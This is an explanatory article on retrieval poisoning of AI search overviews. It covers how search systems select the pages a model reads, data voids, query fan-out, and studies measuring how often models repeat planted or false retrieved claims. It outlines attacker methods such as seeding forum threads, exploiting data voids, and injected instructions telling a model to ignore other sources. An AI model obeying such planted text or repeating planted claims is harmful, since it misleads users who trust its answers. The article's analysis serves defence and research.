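# Retrieval poisoning of AI search overviews: how top-ranked pages can steer a model's answers

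## What it means to poison a search answer

An AI overview is an answer that a language model writes from retrieved web pages and that a search engine or chatbot shows to the user. Retrieval poisoning means placing text where such a system will retrieve it, to change the answers it gives other people. The text can be a new website or one sentence added to a public forum. The attacker does not tamper with the model, the search engine or the user's computer.

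### AI overviews and their audience

A conventional search engine answers a question with a list of links, each with a short extract from the page, called a snippet. The reader picks a site from the list and judges it by its name and appearance. With an AI overview, the system picks the pages and the model condenses them before the reader sees anything. The reader gets a few paragraphs in a uniform style, with the sources reduced to links. A remark by an anonymous forum user and a sentence from a national health service can end up in the same paragraph, with little in the wording to distinguish them.

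An overview also differs from an answer that a chatbot gives from memory. A language model learns from an enormous body of text during training and can then answer many questions without consulting a source. What it learned stays fixed until the developer trains it again, so a page posted today cannot change it tomorrow. *AI Overviews*, a post Google published in May 2024, presented this difference as an advantage of the product, saying that the model works with Google Search's ranking systems and that its answers include only information backed up by top web results. Engineers call such answers grounded. Grounding reduces made-up information, but it also makes the answer depend on what the top results contain.

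"AI Overviews", with capitals, refers to Google's product, which launched in the United States in May 2024 and had expanded to more than 100 countries by the end of that October. Google's AI Mode replaces the results page with a model-written answer and runs several related searches for one question. It began as a trial in March 2025 and opened to all US users in May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), ChatGPT's web search became available to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to all logged-in users on 16 December, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025. The model determines from the question whether to search, or the user can press a button to start a search.

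Google said in its mid-2025 *Q2 earnings call* that AI Overviews had over 2 billion monthly users. By May 2026, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, gave figures of over 2.5 billion for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode. These figures count people who encountered the feature in a given month, whether or not they read an overview or acted on it. Overviews also don't appear above every search. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reported that the marketing firm BrightEdge had found a drop from 84% to 15% in the share of results with an overview. Google disputed the finding, saying BrightEdge had used a narrow and unrepresentative set of queries. Since then, Google has integrated AI further into search. In July 2026, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one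 search experience, and in October The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reported that Google was merging traditional search into the same product.

### How a model answers from retrieved pages

AI search overviews use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents for a question and giving them to a language model to answer from. Suppose someone asks which antivirus program to buy. The system turns the question into one or more search queries and runs them against an index to get a ranked set of results. It takes passages from the top results and puts them in the model's context, along with the question and the developer's standing instructions. The context is all the text the model uses as input when it writes the answer. Finally, the system adds citations, which link to the pages the answer is supposed to be based on.

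*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the usual design of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a knowledge store, a retriever and a generator. The retriever converts the question and the documents into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It then returns the passages closest to the question. Many companies run RAG over a fixed collection of their own documents, so they know what is in it and decide who may add to it.

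Neither condition holds on the open web. A search engine replaces the retriever, and the store is everything that engine has indexed, which anyone can add to. The company that runs the model may not run the search. For example, OpenAI uses outside search providers for ChatGPT, along with material that partner publishers supply directly. Deep-research agents, which Zhang and colleagues studied, repeat the cycle, running dozens of searches for one question before writing a long report with references.

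Systems also vary in how much of a page they give the model. Some pass on only the snippet, and others fetch the full text. A planted sentence can make up a large part of a snippet, whereas in a long discussion thread it is mixed in with everything else people wrote. In both cases it enters the context as ordinary text, in the same form as the genuine passages around it.

### The definition and its neighbours

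Retrieval poisoning means placing text in a source that a system retrieves from, in order to change the answers it gives other people. A person who pastes a false article into their own chat window isn't poisoning retrieval, because only their own answers are affected. The text doesn't have to be false, and placing it counts as poisoning even if no system ever retrieves it.

According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker must first be able to add text somewhere and then get that text in front of the model. Research on poisoned document collections has generally assumed that the attacker can already do the first. On the web, this step is often trivial because so much of what search engines return is user-generated content, such as Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and YouTube comments. The second step is the hard one there, because even a highly relevant page may not be retrieved.

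People regularly confuse retrieval poisoning with the poisoning of training data, in which an attacker plants text for developers to collect and train on. For example, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) used the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* for a piece on a journalist's hoax about hot-dog eating, which chatbots were repeating less than 24 hours after it went online. That speed points to retrieval, because developers do not collect text, train a model and release it in a day, but a search index can take in a new page in that time. Once the owner of a poisoned page takes it down and the search engine drops it, answers built on retrieval lose their source. A falsehood learned in training is spread through the model's parameters and persists until the developer retrains or corrects the model, with no link back to where it came from. The same page can do both kinds of damage if it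 stays up long enough for a developer to collect it.

Indirect prompt injection, like retrieval poisoning, reaches the model through a page it retrieves. The attacker puts instructions to the model in the page, sometimes hidden from human readers, such as a line telling the model to ignore the other sources and recommend a certain shop. Retrieval poisoning in the narrow sense relies on claims, such as a statement that the shop is the best in town. Zhang and colleagues survey both kinds of work under the heading of retrieval poisoning, and a planted command that changes other people's answers does fit the wording of the definition. The distinction still matters because a system has no legitimate reason to follow instructions from a web page. Its designers can aim for a rule that the system may report on retrieved text but never obey it, although such a rule is hard to enforce. No comparable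 rule works against claims, because the system searches the web to find them.

Another kind of injection targets the notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations. If a page or link gets the assistant to store a note that a certain company is a trustworthy source, the note can influence later answers even if the system never retrieves the original page again. This attack reaches one user at a time, whereas a poisoned page can reach anyone who asks a related question. It is also harder for the victim to trace, because later answers may not cite the original page.

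Search engine optimisation, the trade of getting pages to rank well, is much older than retrieval poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the industry at more than $80 billion a year. Pranksters have manipulated rankings too. In Google bombing, people linked a chosen phrase on many websites to a target page until Google ranked that page first for the phrase. Roytburg recalls that in 2005 a search for "miserable failure" led to the White House biography of George W. Bush, and that Google changed its algorithm against such pranks in 2007. The prank changed the order of the search results, and anyone who followed the link found an ordinary official biography. Retrieval poisoning changes the answer itself, so readers can receive the planted claim without following a link.

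Ordinary search optimisation tries to bring visitors to a page and lets them make up their own minds. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is closer to poisoning. It shapes web content so that AI answers mention or cite it more often, for instance by adding statistics and quotations or adopting an authoritative tone. Much of this is harmless, and clear writing with good figures helps human readers too. But an attacker would use the same techniques, and Zhang and colleagues list GEO among the tools for composing a planted passage.

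The last thing easily confused with poisoning is the model's own error. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that no source supports, and they sometimes misread accurate sources. Google said in 2024 that its overviews generally do not hallucinate, but acknowledged a small number of cases in which they had misinterpreted the language of a web page. Checking the cited page helps distinguish these errors from poisoning. If the page contains the claim, the model repeated what it retrieved. If it doesn't, the model probably made the error, although planted text can also influence an answer that doesn't cite it. A screenshot of an absurd answer is weaker evidence than the cited page because it may be fake. Google said many fake screenshots were circulating at the time, including some of supposed overviews on smoking in pregnancy that it says never appeared.

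### Glue, rocks and one-sided pages

The best-known bad overview involved no attacker. Within days of the American launch in May 2024, Google told people who asked why cheese slides off pizza that they could mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a comment posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quoted more of the comment, which promised that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and named a favourite brand. The Daily Dot also noted that the answer was not a complete hallucination, because it had a real, if dubious, source, and that distinction matters for classification.

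Google's AI was not "poisoned" under the definition above, though 404 Media used that word to describe the effect of the random things people post. Nobody writing a joke in about 2013 could have meant to change the output of a product that did not yet exist. The rest happened as it would in an attack: the system retrieved a stranger's text from a public page, the model repeated it as advice, and readers who had never heard of the thread received it. The episode is therefore good evidence that text on a public page can reach readers this way, but it doesn't show how often anyone does this on purpose. 404 Media connected the episode with the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit for its data, though a public thread could also have reached the model through ordinary search.

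A later episode is harder to classify. Roytburg relays a finding by The Verge that a user who asked Google how much glue to put on pizza still got the old recommendation, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the mistake. The journalists had quoted the bad advice to mock it. They acted deliberately and wrote for the public, but they did not want a search engine to recommend glue, so their purpose again keeps the case outside the definition. The episode still shows a problem with corrections, because a page that refutes a false claim usually contains the claim. Reporters at Fortune who tried similar searches soon afterwards got no overview.

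Satire raises the question of what it means for a model to repeat a source correctly. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, Google's system answered from a satirical article in The Onion. Google said that practically nobody had asked this before screenshots of the answer spread, and that few pages treat the question seriously. It called this a data void, meaning a question with so few reliable pages, or none, that one page can fill the results. The satire had also reappeared on the website of a geological software company. This probably mattered because the text no longer came with the warning that readers get from seeing it in The Onion.

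Google said the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that addressed the question. But the overview misrepresented the article, which never seriously claimed that people should eat rocks. This was the model's own misreading, made possible by a shortage of better pages, rather than poisoning. If someone had published a serious-looking page on the benefits of eating gravel to get it into overviews, the output might have been identical, but it would have counted as poisoning. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) calls gullibility a fundamental trait of all language models. "All" may be too strong, since one of the chatbots in Schneier's example did not fall for the hoax, but a tendency toward gullibility is enough for an attacker who can try many questions.

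A page written to be retrieved can also be true in every sentence. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a comparison of its product with four competitors, using correct figures but only the measures on which it wins. This is ordinary advertising if the page was meant for customers, but if the manufacturer wrote it so that a model would condense it into the claim that this product is the best of the five, the act, the location and the purpose are all present and the definition applies. Some will find "poisoning" too harsh a word for true sentences, but the argument for using it is that the reader of the overview gets a false impression without seeing that the seller wrote the comparison, which would have put him on guard. Most publishers presumably write for both customers and models, and nobody can tell from the page how much it was written for each. The definition describes a method, and how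 much of that method to tolerate is a separate decision, like those Google makes in its spam policy.

### Exposure times influence

Whether planted text changes an answer depends on two events. In the first, exposure, the system retrieves the text and it reaches the model. In the second, the model repeats the claim. Influence is the chance of the second event given the first. Zhang and colleagues write E for exposure and M for an answer that mentions the planted item, and state the relation as

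Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

where the last term is the probability of M in those cases in which E has occurred. With made-up numbers: if a system retrieves a poisoned page for half of the relevant questions, and the model repeats the claim in half of those cases, a quarter of the answers carry it. Exposure is a matter of chance even for a single fixed question, because a research agent may word its searches differently from one run to the next and the search engine may rank the results differently.

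The full equation has a second term, Pr[not E] × Pr[M | not E], for answers that contain the claim even though the planted text never reached the model. Zhang and colleagues could drop this term because they observed no such answers, as expected when the planted item is a fictional product that no other page mentions. For a real product, the term may not be zero. The model may recommend a well-known antivirus program because of its training or an honest review, so a researcher has to compare the answers with those from an unpoisoned run before attributing any effect to the attack. Zhang and colleagues count an answer toward M if it contains the item's name, so a warning against the product would also count. They record citation separately because a report can cite a poisoned page without mentioning what the attacker wanted to promote.

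Different people control the two factors. Exposure depends on the platforms that moderate comments, the search engines that rank pages, and the designers who decide which sites a model may draw on. They can often act without settling whether a claim is true, because a new account that posts the same sentence in thirty threads is suspicious regardless of the sentence's content. But blocking a source also removes its honest material. Google describes forums as often a great source of first-hand information, and a system that excluded them would have avoided the glue answer but lost a lot of sensible cooking advice.

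Influence depends on the model and on how its developers have set it up to treat retrieved text. By this stage the text is already in the context, so the remaining options concern how the model judges it. The model can compare passages, attribute a claim to its source instead of asserting it, or decline to answer. A model that demands confirmation will reject true claims that appear on only one page along with false ones, because it cannot distinguish a genuine discovery from a planted lie. The aftermath of the glue episode shows the limits of reducing exposure alone. Removing the old Reddit comment from the results would have left the Business Insider article, which contained the same advice, whereas a model that recognised that people should not eat glue would have been safe with either page.

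Exposure and influence can also rise together. In a data void, a new page has little competition for a place in the results, which raises exposure, and few other retrieved passages contradict it, which probably raises influence too. When the product of the two is low, either factor could be the reason. A system that rarely retrieves planted text but nearly always adopts its claims can produce the same small share of poisoned answers as one that retrieves such text constantly but nearly always discounts it. The first system would stop being secure once someone found a way to get planted pages ranked highly.

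## How a search system chooses the pages a model reads

A model reads text from a planted page only if the page is in the search engine's index, matches at least one of the searches that the system runs, ranks near the top of those results, and supplies one of the few passages that go into the context. Providers publish little about these steps. Most of what outsiders know comes from Google's advice to website owners and from sworn testimony in an antitrust case. To learn more, researchers compare the pages that overviews cite with ordinary search results.

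### From one question to several searches

A question may be long, misspelt or dependent on an earlier one, so the system usually rewrites it before searching. It may also split the question into several searches, a step called query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners describes fan-out as a set of related queries that the model generates and runs at the same time to fetch additional results. In the guide's example, the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" might produce the queries "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on a podcast reported on by Search Engine Journal that the system retrieves results for each sub-query and then combines them into one answer. Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* quotes a Google description of AI Mode that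 refers to "a multitude of queries".

Fan-out changes which pages compete with each other. A page about pulling up dandelions by hand might rank fortieth for the original question, where it competes with general guides to lawn care, but first for "remove weeds without chemicals", a query the user never typed and usually doesn't see. Each sub-query gives someone planting text another chance to have their page retrieved. Google tells publishers that writing a separate page for every possible fan-out query, mainly to manipulate its answers, breaks its spam policy.

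### The index

A search engine looks for results in an index, a database of pages its crawlers have already visited, rather than on the live web. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described Google's index in its 2 September 2025 ruling on remedies in *United States v. Google*, the case over Google's monopoly in search. According to the court, Google crawls trillions of pages, many of them spam or duplicates, gives each page a score, and tries to keep worthless ones out of the index. A page that isn't in the index will probably not appear in the results.

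Google also uses its measures of a page's quality and popularity to decide how often to crawl it again. Its crawler will therefore probably find a sentence added to a busy forum sooner than the first page of an unknown website.

To appear in an AI answer, a page must also be eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. In August 2025, Google's *AI Features and Your Website* stated that there were no further requirements. The current guide adds one: the site must be included in generative AI features in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. The change goes with an opt-out control, which Google began testing and announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The control gives publishers a say over the use of their work but does nothing against poisoning, because whoever plants a page wants the system to use it. If enough reliable publishers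 opted out, planted pages would have less competition.

### Matching words and matching meanings

The oldest way to search an index is by keyword. For each word, the search engine keeps a list of the pages that contain it, and it gives rare words more weight than common ones. This method is fast and good at finding an exact product name, but it can miss a helpful page on "dandelions in turf" when the query is about weeds in a lawn.

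Embedding retrieval deals with that problem by comparing the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for their meanings. The usual way to measure how close two embeddings a and b are is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses three. If the lawn query has the embedding (3, 1, 0) and the dandelion page has (2, 1, 0), their similarity is 7 / (√10 × √5), or about 0.99. For a page on mower engines with the embedding (0, 1, 3), it is 1 / 10, or 0.1. The system would retrieve the dandelion page even if that page never used the word "weed".

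Google's ranking model RankEmbed uses embeddings. The District Court described it as a deep-learning system that can identify the best documents to retrieve even if the query lacks certain terms. Google trains it on part of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores for search results. It needs a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used yet produces better results, and it helped most with rare queries. This fits the advice in Google's guide that publishers needn't anticipate every phrasing of a question, because Google's systems recognize synonyms.

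Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, which has little to do with whether either is true. A page recommending salt for lawn weeds and a page warning that salt will kill the grass use much the same vocabulary, so they may score about equally against a user's question about salting weeds.

The first retrieval is quick and rough because it has to cover an enormous index. Search systems commonly then re-rank the candidates with slower methods that would take too much computation to run on every page. Google scores pages with what the court called signals. Some are simple counts, such as how many people clicked on a page for a given query. Google combines these into a small number of top-level signals, which include quality, popularity and the output of RankEmbed. The quality signal is based partly on PageRank, which reflects how many pages link to a page and how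 important those pages are. A newly registered website has few such links. A comment on an established site may benefit from the links that the site's domain has collected over years, though the court did not say how much.

### Pooling the results and cutting them down

After fan-out, the system has several ranked lists and needs one set of pages. Google's guide gives no rule for merging them, and other providers don't publish theirs either. A common method in search engineering is reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up a score for each page over all the lists in which it appears:

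score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system runs five sub-searches for the weedy lawn. A general guide to lawn care ranks third in all five, so its score is 5 × 1/63, or 0.079. The dandelion page ranks first in one list and doesn't appear in the others, so its score is 1/61, or 0.016. The general guide scores nearly five times as high, though it never ranks first. Much of this effect comes from the constant 60, which makes a first place count for only about 15% more than a tenth place. Even a page that ranked tenth in two lists would score 0.029, which is higher than the dandelion page's score.

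Under another plausible rule, the system takes the top result from each sub-search, which would include the dandelion page and leave out the general guide. An attacker would have to choose between a page that ranks moderately well for many related queries and one that ranks first for a single narrow query, without knowing which rule the system uses. Under reciprocal rank fusion, text on a page that already ranks for many queries is more likely to work, and the same Reddit pages do recur across related questions in the experiments described in a later section.

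Finally, the system cuts the pooled pages down to what it will put in the context. It may keep only the snippets, or it may split each page into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs and keep those that best match the question. A sentence planted at the bottom of a long thread may therefore never reach the model, even if the system selects the page. Google tells publishers that they don't need to divide up their pages, because its systems can pick out the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. The links under its overviews show some of this selection. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the links from thousands of overviews. Some links contain a text fragment, an addition to the web address that makes the browser jump to a particular passage, which the researchers treated as a clue to the passage Google meant to cite.

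### FastSearch and AI Overviews

The most specific information about how Google supplies web results to its models comes from a short paragraph in the District Court's findings, based on testimony by Google executive Elizabeth Reid. Google grounds its Gemini models with a proprietary technology called FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed signals to produce an abbreviated, ranked list of web results that a model can use to write a grounded answer. FastSearch is faster than Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower quality than fully ranked results. Google has built FastSearch into Vertex AI, a service for business customers, and uses the same service to ground the Gemini app in web results.

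The court doesn't mention FastSearch in its account of AI Overviews, a few pages earlier. It describes a language model that summarises "the search results that come back" when a user enters a query. AI Overviews may well use FastSearch, since the court found that they run on a custom Gemini-based model and that Google grounds Gemini models with FastSearch, but this is an inference. Google has already run a full search for the results page on which an AI Overview appears, so it could give the model those results and not need a faster substitute.

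A commentary in Tech Policy Press correctly applies the court's FastSearch passage only to Gemini. But the court's finding doesn't support the commentary's inference that grounding needs only "a smaller set of targeted, high-quality websites". A search that returns fewer documents can still draw them from the whole index, and the court described FastSearch's results as worse than those of full Search.

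If AI Overviews relied on FastSearch, a planted page would probably have to satisfy fewer of Google's ranking signals than it would to reach the top of the ordinary results, and closeness in meaning to the query would count for more. Google says in its guide that its AI features rely on the core Search ranking systems. The two accounts can both be true, since RankEmbed is one of the main signals in Google Search. The testimony dates from the first half of 2025, and Google has rebuilt its search product since then.

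### ChatGPT and Copilot

The court record contains testimony about other companies but few technical details. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, told the District Court that OpenAI began building its own index because of problems with the quality of outside search providers. OpenAI initially aimed to answer 80% of its traffic from that index, and Turley described the work as a multi-year project. ChatGPT may thus draw on OpenAI's index or someone else's to answer a question, and a page missing from one may be in the other. Perplexity, a smaller company that makes an AI search engine, spent $10 million on its own index.

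Microsoft's arrangement is simpler. Its witness Schechter explained that the chatbot writes a query, sends it to Bing, and reads the results. According to another witness, Microsoft's assistant Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking, which also determines the order of the citations. Someone who pushes a page up in Bing therefore also improves its position in Copilot. Schechter added that AI products treat search results as fact, so bad results lead directly to bad answers.

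### How far cited pages match the top ten

Google's AI overviews often cite domains outside the top ten search results, so running the same search gives only a partial estimate of a page's exposure. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States and got an overview for 7,583 of them. The overviews cited a median of eight references. On average, 31.5% of the cited domains appeared among the first five results, 48.0% among the first ten, and 70.2% anywhere on the first page, which held about 32 links because the researchers counted every link on it. The other 29.8% did not appear on the first page.

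These figures compare websites rather than individual pages. If the overview cites one YouTube video and the results list another, the two count as a match, so the overlap between pages must be lower.

Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for overviews by a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. Fan-out could also explain their results. The researchers compared the citations with the results for the original query, but the overview may also have drawn on results for sub-queries, and the same ranking algorithm returns different pages for "remove weeds without chemicals" than for the lawn question. The researchers can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Either way, the cited sites from outside the first page were mostly respectable. They averaged 0.757 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings, against 0.724 for those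 on the first page.

AI Overviews compared less favourably with ordinary results on medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that health overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. About 27% of the overviews' sources were among those top five, close to the figure for trending queries. The overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than the ordinary results did, and academic health systems and government services less often. This seems to contradict the finding that overviews cite more credible sites than the first page does, but much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. The full first page includes many social media links. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five results, which are the links most people click, the advantage disappeared, and the top three results were slightly more credible than the overviews'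 sources.

Other measurements suggest that overlap is even lower outside AI Overviews. The literature review in *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites Grossman and colleagues, who ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini and compared the sources by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of ten that share three sources have a similarity of 0.18. The average was below 0.2, even though all three products belong to Google. The review also cites a 2025 commercial measurement by Linehan, based on 15,000 prompts, in which only 12% of the pages cited by four chatbots ranked in Google's top ten for the same prompt. The figure was 28.6% for Perplexity and about 8% for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. These numbers count exact pages, so they are not directly comparable with the domain figures.

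All of these studies use citations, which are an imperfect record of what the model read because a system can retrieve and use a page without citing it. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into separate claims and found that 7.0% of the claims were not addressed by any cited page they could read. Some of those claims probably came from cited social media pages, which the researchers did not collect. Still, a page can be cited without ranking high on Google, and a high rank doesn't guarantee a citation. Outsiders can't directly measure which pages the model reads in any of these products.

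### How much of the material the public can write

An attacker who can add text to a page that already ranks doesn't need to build up a website. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how many citations go to such sources. They wrote 20 questions about policy and ideology and asked each one about nine Japanese and five American parties, 280 questions in all. On 4 September 2025, they put each of the 280 five times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search turned on, which produced 4,200 answers.

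The researchers then sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be to publish on them. A party's own website counted as a primary source for questions about that party. University and government sites had a high barrier, and news and company sites had a medium one. The low-barrier group was platforms where anyone can post after registering, such as Reddit and X, and sites owned by individuals, such as personal blogs.

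The share of low-barrier sources depended strongly on the model and the country. For Gemini it was 30.9% on American questions and 19.9% on Japanese ones, and for GPT-5 it was 7.2% on Japanese questions. The paper's summary puts the share at approximately 30%, but of these figures only Gemini's on American questions is close to that. Zhang and colleagues later cited the results more accurately as a range of 7 to 30%. American answers cited outside sources more often, since party websites supplied 27% to 44% of their citations, compared with 61% to 63% in Japan. For two small American parties, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, the share of low-barrier sources rose to around 40% with Gemini and Claude, while GPT-5 took more than 90% of its citations from the parties.

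"Low-barrier" pages include more than those the public can edit. Anyone can start a blog, but only its owner can edit it, and a new blog has to rank before a system will retrieve it. An attacker can avoid that work by replying to a thread that already ranks. Mochizuki and colleagues did not plant anything, so their results show an opportunity for an attack, not an actual attack. Three of the four named authors are affiliated with QueryLift, a Tokyo company.

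The researchers also measured how closely the answers followed each source. They split answers and cited pages into sentences, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and kept the highest value for each page. Party websites and high-barrier sources made up more of the close matches (a similarity of at least 0.9), while low-barrier sources were more common among pages whose best match was weak. The models may have relied less on forum posts, or they may have reworded them more heavily because people write informally there. Similarity scores don't show which explanation is right or which source supplied the decisive claim.

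Google's overviews on trending topics contained less of this material. Xu and colleagues counted 14.2% of cited links as user-generated content, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first results page. They left out Wikipedia because its community has editorial rules. Including it would add 4.4 percentage points, for a total of nearly 19%. The share was 10.7% for health and above 25% for shopping, cars and beauty, although those last three categories had few citations. Outsiders also can't write on some of the linked pages, such as a football club's official Instagram account.

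Reddit supplied less than 1% of the overviews' citations in this sample, but an industry analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues found it to be the most cited domain across the major AI services, and especially prominent when people ask what to buy. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Half of the trending queries concerned sport, and only 158 of the 55,393 fell under shopping. A study of trending searches therefore provides little evidence about the questions whose answers a seller would most like to influence.

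### Data voids and new pages

Pages compete at every step described so far, but in a data void there is hardly any competition. Embedding retrieval makes this worse because it always has a closest page, however distant, and returns that page unless the designers have set a minimum score. A keyword search returns nothing if no page contains the words. With embedding retrieval, a single page on an obscure subject can rank first because no other page is near the query.

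No public count of data voids exists, but figures on rare searches give some idea of where to look. The District Court cited a study of Bing covering 12 months in 2021 and 2022, in which more than 38.7% of desktop searches were for queries entered fewer than 100 times. Search executives told the court of an "80–20 problem": a company can fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the remaining 20% depend on obscure sources that are hard to find. Turley said that OpenAI may not even know such sources exist. A question can therefore be a data void for one provider but not another if only one has indexed a good page on it.

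A rarely asked question isn't necessarily a void. Few people ask how to bleed a particular 1980s boiler, but a search can still find a good answer if the manufacturer's manual is online. A popular question can be a void, as when thousands of people ask about a new product before any independent review appears. Fan-out probably creates more voids, because sub-queries tend to be narrower than the original question. The question about the weedy lawn has plenty of good pages, but one of its sub-queries may be about a specific weedkiller that only its manufacturer has written about.

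In principle, Google has a safeguard. Reid testified that an overview appears when Google judges it to be high-quality information and a useful addition to the page. In practice, overviews are most common on long, specific questions, for which good pages also seem most likely to be scarce. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, and for 58.1% of queries with six words or more.

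Recency also matters because companies ground their models in search results partly to make up for outdated training data. Google describes retrieval as a way to find "up-to-date web pages", but its guide doesn't state how much weight a page's age carries. Zhang and colleagues note that search engines may rank older content lower or drop it from the index, but that new content takes time to appear in results. A preference for recent pages would help a new planted page compete with an older, better one, and its owner could update it regularly to prolong that advantage. Companies that publish lists ranking their own products first also have a reason to put the current year in the title.

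Breaking news creates demand for fresh pages before many exist. On 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II launch, 32.1% of the queries in the study by Xu and colleagues returned an overview, compared with 13.7% over the whole period. The researchers caution against reading this as a general effect of busy days. Established news organisations publish pages about a major launch within minutes, but after a local accident or a rumour about a small company, the first page to reach the index may be the only relevant result for hours.

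## Why a few pages can decide the answer

Once a system has retrieved a planted page, the result depends on influence, the chance that the model repeats the page's claim. The argument that this chance is high has six premises. The context holds only a few sources, and the model relies on them more than on what it learned in training. It detects relevance better than credibility, and it gives more weight to passages near the top. It treats copies of a claim as agreement, but does not discount a claim that other pages fail to mention. Researchers have tested all six premises to some extent, mostly in the laboratory. The effect of position has weakened most in newer models, at least for factual questions. Models still rely heavily on retrieved text when they learned nothing about the subject in training.

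### Few sources in the context

The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited a median of eight references. Designers have good reason to keep the number low. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) ran questions from three public test sets through four retrieval pipelines and counted the passages that helped answer each question. As they retrieved more passages, the chance of finding at least one useful passage soon levelled off, especially with a re-ranker, while the share of useful passages kept falling. They concluded that retrieving more than about ten passages would mostly add irrelevant text.

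Some of the irrelevant text was also misleading. The researchers gave a model one question q and one passage p that did not contain the answer, and told it to decline if it couldn't find one. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway:

DE(p) = 1 − Pr[no response | q, p]

A passage counted as a hard distractor if this value exceeded 0.8. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten results from embedding retrieval contained at least one. The better retrieval pipelines also returned passages that were more distracting, because the retriever and the model tend to mistake the same passages for answers. Nobody had planted these passages, but an attacker who writes a page to match a question is deliberately trying to create the same resemblance to an answer.

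A planted sentence can affect the answer even when it makes up little of the context. Zhang and colleagues added promotional text to complete Reddit threads, where it came to no more than 4% of the words. Research agents that retrieved the text still mentioned the promoted item in 30 to 53% of their reports. A thread may contain hundreds of sentences, but only a few of them name a product in answer to the question.

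### Retrieved text against trained knowledge

A model could in principle reject a false page that contradicts what it learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and put them to six models, first without any document and then with one in which they had altered the answer. They changed most numerical answers to values between a tenth and ten times the original.

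When GPT-4o's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's error 60.8% of the time, kept its own answer 32.7% of the time, and gave a third answer in the remaining cases. Claude Opus adopted the error only 31.3% of the time. The rate of over 60% in the paper's summary applies only to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When its memory was wrong and the document was right, Claude Opus switched to the document's answer about 90% of the time, as often as GPT-4o did, so it wasn't simply distrusting documents.

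The models were less likely to adopt a document's value the further it was from the answer they gave without the document. For example, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. Without a document it answered 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but adopted 45 mg. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed with a moderately false value than an absurd one, and in medicine the moderately false value can also be more dangerous. Models also adopted the document's value more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own first answer.

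Wu and colleagues repeated part of the test with four more documents in the context, chosen for their similarity to the question. GPT-4o and Claude Opus then adopted the planted error less often, which supports the premise that each source has more influence when there are fewer of them. But the models' overall accuracy also fell, because they more often gave an answer that matched neither the document nor their memory.

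No one seems to have fully repeated ClashEval on newer models. The closest match is part of an experiment in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), which showed models short news reports and asked whether a claim was true or false. Of 80 claims that contradicted known facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% without any report, 16% after three identical reports, and 31% after three reports in different words. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, accepted 6%, 31% and 51%. These rates are lower than GPT-4o's in ClashEval, despite the additional reports. Some of the difference may come from the task, since asking a model to judge a claim invites more suspicion than asking it to answer from a document.

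A model that favors its training over search results this way will reject some lies, but it will also reject news, and access to news is one of the main reasons for connecting it to a search engine. The same experiment included 80 legitimate updates to known facts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 11% of them after three identical reports and 41% after three differently worded ones.

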